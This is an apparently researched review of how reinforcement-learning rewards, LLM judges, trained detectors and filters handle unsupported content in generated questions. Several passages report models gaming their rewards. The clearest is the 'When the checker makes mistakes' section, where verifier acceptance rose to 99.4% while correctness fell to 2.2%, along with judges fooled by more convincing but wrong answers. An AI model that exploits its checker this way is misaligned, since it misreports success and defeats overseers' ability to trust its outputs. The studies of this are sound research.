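$$R = r_{acc}\,\mathbb{1}[r_{faith} > 0] + 0.5\,r_{faith} + 0.2\,r_{valid} + 0.1\,r_{concise}$$

r_acc is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If every claim's citations support it with a probability above 0.7, r_faith is the average of those probabilities; otherwise it is −0.5. The last two terms reward relevant search results and penalise additional searches.

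The indicator 𝟙 works as a gate. Leaving aside the last two terms, a correct answer whose claims average 0.9 earns 1.45. One unsupported claim turns this into −0.25, however good the answer is. The table shows what the gate and the rest of the faithfulness reward contributed:

| Training | Correct answers | Fabricated claims | Match with physicians' claims (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 |
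| Reward for correct answers only | 74.6% | 31.8% | 58.7 |
| Full reward without the gate | 75.0% | 12.8% | 74.2 |
| Full reward | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 |

A claim counts as fabricated if it has no citation or if its citations don't support it. Rewarding only correct answers nearly doubled the share of such claims, while the full reward cut that share to 4.7% without reducing answer accuracy. GPT-5.5, which was not used in training, judged the claims, and physicians' checks largely agreed with its judgments.

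The last column suggests that the model didn't avoid fabrication by writing almost nothing. But F1 also rises when a model drops claims that don't match, so the model may still have left some content out.

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports a similar problem in small reasoning models that answer questions from supplied documents. Rewarding only the final answer made their reasoning less faithful to the documents, even when the answer was correct. Scoring individual steps reduced the problem.

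### When the checker makes mistakes

A model can learn to exploit a support checker that is used as a reward. In an experiment by Moya, Thornley and Lin (*Verifier Errors in RLVR*, 2026), an imperfect verifier's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4% during training while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. They designed the task to expose this failure, so the figures don't measure how common it is elsewhere.

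One remedy is to check some outputs by a method the reward doesn't use. Moya and colleagues prove that wrong answers accepted by the reward can't be detected from the training record alone, because the record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. When they audited about a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% of the final answers were correct.

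Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used a hidden answer key to check a model trained on its own judgements of mathematics answers. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, but accuracy stayed near 20%. When three different judges had to agree, they still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. Making the judge commit to its own answer first reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to 1%. This step would not help with the Ellis question, because a judge working from the passage would also answer 1931.

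The human ratings in Roit and colleagues' experiment are a more encouraging held-out check. The classifier's score rose by 31 percentage points and the human rating rose by 29, so the improvement was real, even though the classifier missed many of the remaining errors.

Using several rewards can also help, as it did in event extraction, but how they are combined matters. When Xie and colleagues added their rewards, a high answerability score could make up for a low relevance score. A gate prevents this, but only for faults the checker detects.

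Researchers can also combine reinforcement learning with supervised training. Roit and colleagues mention an earlier summarisation system that alternated the two, and they constrain their own model to stay close to the supervised one for a similar purpose. Hosking and Riedel also kept a supervised loss, but their question generator still exploited its rewards. In the summarisation experiment, the stronger constraint left far more unsupported summaries than the weaker one, although a difference in sampling settings may have contributed.

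### Applying these rewards to questions

None of these experiments trained a question generator, but the incentive to say less should still apply because it follows from how the reward is calculated. "When did the mayor open the bridge?" is safer than the version with "Mayor Ellis", and leaving out the name improves the question. But a vague question like "What happened in 1931?" is also safe. A multi-hop question needs several descriptions, and any of them could lack support, so a reward for support alone might push a generator towards vague or simple questions. To measure this, researchers would have to count how many facts each question needs, since a question has no fixed list of arguments to check for omissions.

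The word-for-word test is the easiest to transfer, because a program can look up the names in a question as it does event arguments. But the test would accept questions that combine the passage's names in nonsensical ways, like the 2020 question that attributed an album to a film. An entailment classifier could catch some of these, but it needs a statement to judge, so a program would first have to turn the Ellis question into its presupposition, "Mayor Ellis opened the bridge". The generator could also exploit any mistakes in that step.

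The medical experiment gives a reason to suspect that answerability rewards increase invented content, since they too depend only on the answer. But that experiment involved fabricated citations rather than ghost entities, and a question writer may respond differently. An entailment reward might also miss many ghost entities, since most of the errors left in the summaries were small additions such as names and places. Adding a separate check on names would address this, but these studies did not test the combination on questions.

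## Detecting unsupported content and filtering it out

Developers can run a check for unsupported content on finished questions, either to count the faulty ones or to discard them, instead of building it into the reward. The result depends heavily on the check. For example, suppose the passage reads "The bridge in the French capital was opened by the mayor in 1931." A good check should reject a question that asks in what year Mayor Ellis opened the bridge, and one that asks why its opening was delayed. It should accept a question that asks who opened the bridge in Paris, because the passage implies that name.

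### The bridge questions under each check

Name matching checks whether each name in the question appears in the passage, so it flags "Ellis" but passes the delay question, which has no names. It also wrongly flags "Paris", because it only compares spellings. The wrong-entity percentage that Maheshwari and colleagues used has the same two weaknesses.

A question-answering model can ignore "Ellis" and return 1931 with high confidence, just as SpanBERT's confidence was high for the question about Terry's Store. It finds no cause for the delay, so its confidence on that question should be low. It answers the Paris question with "the mayor".

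All three questions are about the bridge's opening, so a relevance classifier would probably pass them all. A classifier trained on swapped names, like the one Xie and colleagues built, might flag "Ellis", but it might also flag "Paris".

An entailment classifier would check whether the passage supports what each question presupposes. Only the Paris question's presupposition, "Someone opened the bridge in Paris", follows from the passage, so the classifier should reject the other two questions. It might still accept "Ellis", just as Roit and colleagues' classifier accepted small additions.

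An LLM judge's instructions matter most. A judge told only to check whether 1931 is the right answer will probably accept the Ellis question, much as the judges in Thorne and colleagues' experiment passed the museum questions. A judge told to list every assumption in the question and find support for each in the passage should catch both Ellis and the delay. A careful human reader should catch them too, but someone who is just trying to answer the question may accept the mayor's surname.

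The verdicts in this table are predictions from how each check works, not test results:

| Check | Ellis (unsupported) | Delay (unsupported) | Paris (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name matching | Catches | Misses | Wrongly flags |
| Answering model's confidence | Misses | Catches | Accepts |
| Relevance classifier | Probably misses | Probably misses | Probably accepts |
| Entailment classifier | Should catch, but may miss | Catches | Accepts if it knows the capital |
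| LLM judge, asked about the answer | Misses | Catches | Accepts |
| LLM judge, asked about every assumption | Catches | Catches | Accepts |
| Careful human reader | Catches | Catches | Accepts |

Name matching and an answering model would together catch both unsupported questions, though they would still flag "Paris". Neither method would catch "In what year did the bridge finally open after the delay?", because the question contains no names and the passage contains an answer to it.

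### How question metrics compare with human ratings

*RQUGE* (Mohammadshahi, Scialom and colleagues, 2022) uses an answering model to score generated questions. This model answers the question from the passage, and a second model compares that answer with the intended one and gives a score from 1 to 5. Because the metric doesn't compare the question with one written by a human, it doesn't penalise a good question for unusual wording. Three volunteers rated 600 generated questions, and RQUGE's scores had a correlation of 0.604 with their answerability ratings, compared with 0.366 for the best of the 12 other metrics.

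RQUGE was much worse at detecting wrong names than negation. Mohammadshahi and colleagues corrupted human questions and tested whether the scores separated them from valid paraphrases. The area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing, was 0.76 for negated questions but only 0.57 for questions with one name swapped for another from the passage. These swaps often change the correct answer, as when a question about plague deaths in Italy becomes one about Prussia. "Ellis" doesn't change the answer, 1931, so it should be even harder to detect. But the metric can sometimes detect a small change. The score fell to the minimum when "East-Central Europe" became "West-Central Europe" in a question about Warsaw's medical facilities.

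In *QGEval*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested RQUGE and 14 other metrics on 3,000 questions about 200 passages. Fourteen models and the original human authors had written the questions. Three postgraduate students rated each question from 1 to 3 on seven qualities. Consistency is the closest of these to a rating of unsupported content, since it covers whether the question agrees with the passage "without any contradictions or hallucinations".

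A question can be relevant to a passage but inconsistent with it. One passage mentions a Taoist text inscribed with the name of Töregene Khatun, the wife of Ögedei. A model asked which "Mongol ruler" had their name inscribed on one of the first printed works sponsored by the Mongols. The students gave this question the highest score for relevance and the lowest for consistency. Name matching would probably accept it because the unsupported detail is the word "ruler", not a name.

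In *ErrEval*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) later tested LLM judges on the same ratings. They also trained a small classifier to identify faults in each question and gave its findings to the judges. The table shows how strongly each method's scores in the two papers correlated with the students' ratings. "Answer match" is whether the intended answer fits the question.

| Method | Consistency | Answerability | Answer match |
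|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| BERTScore | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| RQUGE | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku with the fault classifier | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

RQUGE did best on answer match, which it was designed to measure, and poorly on consistency. The LLM judges were better on consistency, but a correlation of 0.30 accounts for only 9% of the variation in the ratings. These judges are now old, and newer ones may do better.

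The ratings also limit how high the correlations can be. The average consistency score was 2.93 out of 3, so there were few inconsistent questions to detect, and the human-written questions scored slightly below that average. The students also found consistency hard to judge. In their first round, they agreed less on consistency than on any of the other six qualities, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.18 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Alpha rose to 0.45 after they reviewed their disagreements.

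### Naming the fault

The classifier in *ErrEval* uses ten fault labels and one for questions without faults. "Factual Error" means the question contradicts the passage, and "Information Not Mentioned" means it asks for something the passage doesn't contain. The delay question fits the second label. The Ellis question fits neither, because nothing in the passage contradicts the name and the passage contains the year. A judge that relies on these labels could therefore get no warning about a ghost entity.

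A judge scores questions better when it is given their fault labels. When people supplied the labels for 300 questions, the judge's correlation with human ratings rose by an average of 56.6%. When the larger version of the trained classifier supplied them, the average gain across four judges was 13.2%. The two figures come from different sets of questions, but they suggest that finding a fault is harder than scoring a question once the fault is known.

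In *Hallucination-Free Automatic Question & Answer Generation for Intuitive Learning*, Wang and Katsaggelos (2026) sort faults in generated multiple-choice exam questions into four types: an explanation that doesn't match the answer, an impossible question, a factual error and a mathematical error. None of these involves a source document. The test for factual errors compares the claims in the explanation with a reference collection of known facts, so a detail that is true but absent from the source textbook would pass.

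Wang and Katsaggelos use one agent to write a question and others to check it for the four faults and send it back for revision. They report that the hallucination rate fell by about half after one revision and by more than 90% after seven. They don't give the number of questions or compare the results with human judgements, so some of the drop could come from the writing agent learning to pass the checks.

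*LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi et al., 2025) uses a model to describe faults in free text. Given the input, the correct answer and the generated output, the model identifies the most important problem. It then adds the problem to an existing category or creates a new one, which gives developers a list of common faults with counts. GPT-4o identified the same problem as a human annotator in 66% of 297 outputs from 12 datasets, compared with 31% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Every output already had a known problem, so the test doesn't measure how often a model would detect a ghost entity in a question that looks sound.

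### Agreement depends on the raters

Some studies report much better agreement between LLM judges and people. *From Answers to Questions* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1's scores for educational questions were more than 88% consistent with human scores in every category. But such a figure can be high because most questions are good. In most categories, the judge also ranked three question-writing models in the same order as people did, though a random ranking would match the human order in any given category one time in six.

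A model's ratings can be close to human ratings on average but differ on individual cases. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 rated how well a student policy assistant's answers were grounded in retrieved text. Its average was 1.67 out of 2, close to the human average of 1.63, but Cohen's kappa, which measures case-by-case agreement, was only 0.40. A judge like this could estimate the overall rate of unsupported content fairly well but still be poor at identifying which items to filter out.

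The choice of human raters can matter even more. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one LLM judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. For consistency with the source article, the judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with those of three experts and 0.03 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers agreed with each other fairly well, so they weren't answering at random. The experts' ratings were no better than the judge's at predicting the crowdworkers' ratings. The experts had seen each other's scores before a second round, so expertise may not explain the whole difference. A high correlation therefore means little unless researchers say whose ratings they used.

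### Trained detectors

Researchers also train small models to detect unsupported content. In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count a claim as hallucinated if it contradicts the document or can't be verified from it, a definition that would cover both Ellis and the delay. They train a generator to write hallucinated answers that the detector often misses, then train the detector on those answers.

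At first the generator could earn a high reward by writing a supported answer, because the detector would correctly leave it unflagged. Yang and colleagues therefore rewarded an output only if it lacked the correct answer or contained a name that was in neither the question nor the documents. With this rule, nine of ten sampled outputs were real hallucinations, compared with none without it.

RAGTruth is a set of model outputs with human labels. On its answers to questions, GPT-4o without written reasoning caught 88% of the hallucinated answers, but only 33% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated. A 7-billion-parameter detector trained on human labels and then through self-play caught 78%, and 77% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated. Newer general models perform about as well as specialised detectors. On a collection of 11 tests, GPT-5.2 had an F1 score of 86.1, compared with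 86.4 for the specialised detector FaithLens and 84.4 for a 4-billion-parameter detector trained by self-play.

Other detectors have also done well on conversation. In *TEA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support chatbots, human annotators confirmed 89% of the responses that an automatic check had flagged as ungrounded. But *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2025) found only weak correlations between the hallucination metrics it compared. All of these tests used answers, summaries or dialogue, so they don't show how well the detectors would find a presupposition in a question.

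When a detector is used as a filter, its false alarms remove sound questions. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 questions contain unsupported content, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the sound questions. It removes 40 faulty questions and 95 sound ones. The share of faulty questions falls from 5% to about 1.2%, but most of the discarded questions are sound. That may be acceptable when new questions are easy to generate, as long as the detector doesn't consistently remove a particular kind of useful question.

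### Filtering generated search queries

Doc2Query predicts queries people might use to find a passage and adds them to its text, so that a keyword search can find the passage through words it didn't originally contain. But Gospodinov, MacAvaney and Macdonald (2023) argued in *Doc2Query--* that many of the added queries contain hallucinated content and make the search worse.

Gospodinov and colleagues give the example of a passage that says barley was one of the first cultivated grains. The model generated "where does barley originate", which the passage doesn't answer. Under the definitions used for the bridge questions, this query is unanswerable but adds no unsupported content, because barley must have originated somewhere. Their use of "hallucination" therefore covers more than unsupported content.

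They filter the queries as follows:

1. A Doc2Query model writes 80 queries for each passage.
2. A relevance model scores each query against its passage.
3. A program keeps the highest-scoring 30% across the whole collection and adds them to their passages.

In symbols, the new version of a document d is

$$d' = \text{Concat}\left(d, \{q \in e(d) : s(q, d) \ge t\}\right)$$

where e(d) is the set of generated queries, s is the relevance score and t is the cutoff. One cutoff applies to the whole collection, so a passage can keep many queries or lose all of them.

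The researchers measured search quality by reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the first relevant result is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, and 0 if it isn't in the top ten. On the set used to tune the system, filtering raised the average by 16%, from 0.279 to 0.323. On a separate set, the average rose from 0.267 to 0.316. Filtering also made the search index 33% smaller and reduced the average search time by 23%. Scoring the queries took a lot of computing power, but using the same amount to generate extra queries without filtering gave worse results.

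Adding words that a document lacks can also help searchers find it. Someone who searches for "Paris bridge" may not find a passage that only mentions "the French capital". Adding the Paris question solves that problem, but a filter based on name matching would remove the word the searcher needs. Gospodinov and colleagues describe this mismatch between searchers' words and documents' words as a central problem in the field. Their results also support adding queries. Keyword search scored 0.185 without them, and unfiltered queries raised the score by 0.094, about twice as much as filtering then added.

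Added words can help even if some of them do harm, so the two views are compatible. *Tracing and Taming Hallucinated Terms via Subsequence-Association Filtering and Breadth-Aware Selection* (2026), a later paper on search, cites evidence on both points from a related method that adds generated text to the searcher's query. This text can introduce entities that don't exist, and it helps mainly when it contains content that the correct documents support.

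Gospodinov and colleagues didn't count how many of the discarded queries contained invented details. The filter removed 70% of all queries, so it probably discarded many that were just vague or unhelpful. It might also have kept the Ellis question, which closely resembles the passage. Search improved, which shows that filtering by relevance works, but not that ghost entities caused the harm.

### Filtering textbook questions by their answers

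Damastuti, Gumelar and Firmansyah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Supervised LLM Question Generation from Educational Textbooks*, used a simpler test, checking whether the answer occurs in the book. They had GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 2.0 Flash write 566 questions from Indonesian primary school textbooks, using a strict prompt and a loose one. The strict prompt had seven rules, including that the answer must exist in the text and that the model must quote its source. The loose prompt had two rules.

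The book contained the answer to 97.9% of the questions written with the strict prompt, 82.0% with a medium prompt and 72.8% with the loose one. It contained the answer to 94.2% of factual questions and 70.2% of story problems.

Damastuti and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a small network to accept or reject finished questions, without changing the models that wrote them. On 170 test questions, the network rejected 26 and kept 144, all of which had answers in the book. A one-line rule that looked up the answer gave identical results. This is unsurprising because the lookup result was one of the network's six inputs, and the evaluation favored decisions that matched it. The researchers acknowledge that the learned filter had no measurable advantage.

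They conclude that the prompt matters more than filtering, but the experiment doesn't quite compare the two. If a filter applies the same test as the evaluation, every question it keeps will pass, so its benefit depends on how many failures the prompt leaves. Filtering would raise the pass rate by about 27 percentage points after the loose prompt and by only two after the strict one. The stronger reason to improve the prompt first is that developers then discard fewer questions.

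Looking up the answer is also a poor test of whether the source supports the question, since the Ellis question would pass. If the source is a whole textbook, a short answer such as "5" could appear on an unrelated page. The test can also reject sound questions. Damastuti and colleagues warn that it could reject "5" if the book has the Indonesian word "lima" instead. Their system also rejected a problem in which Budi has three pens and finds five more, though a child can solve it by addition and only has to imagine Budi and the pens.
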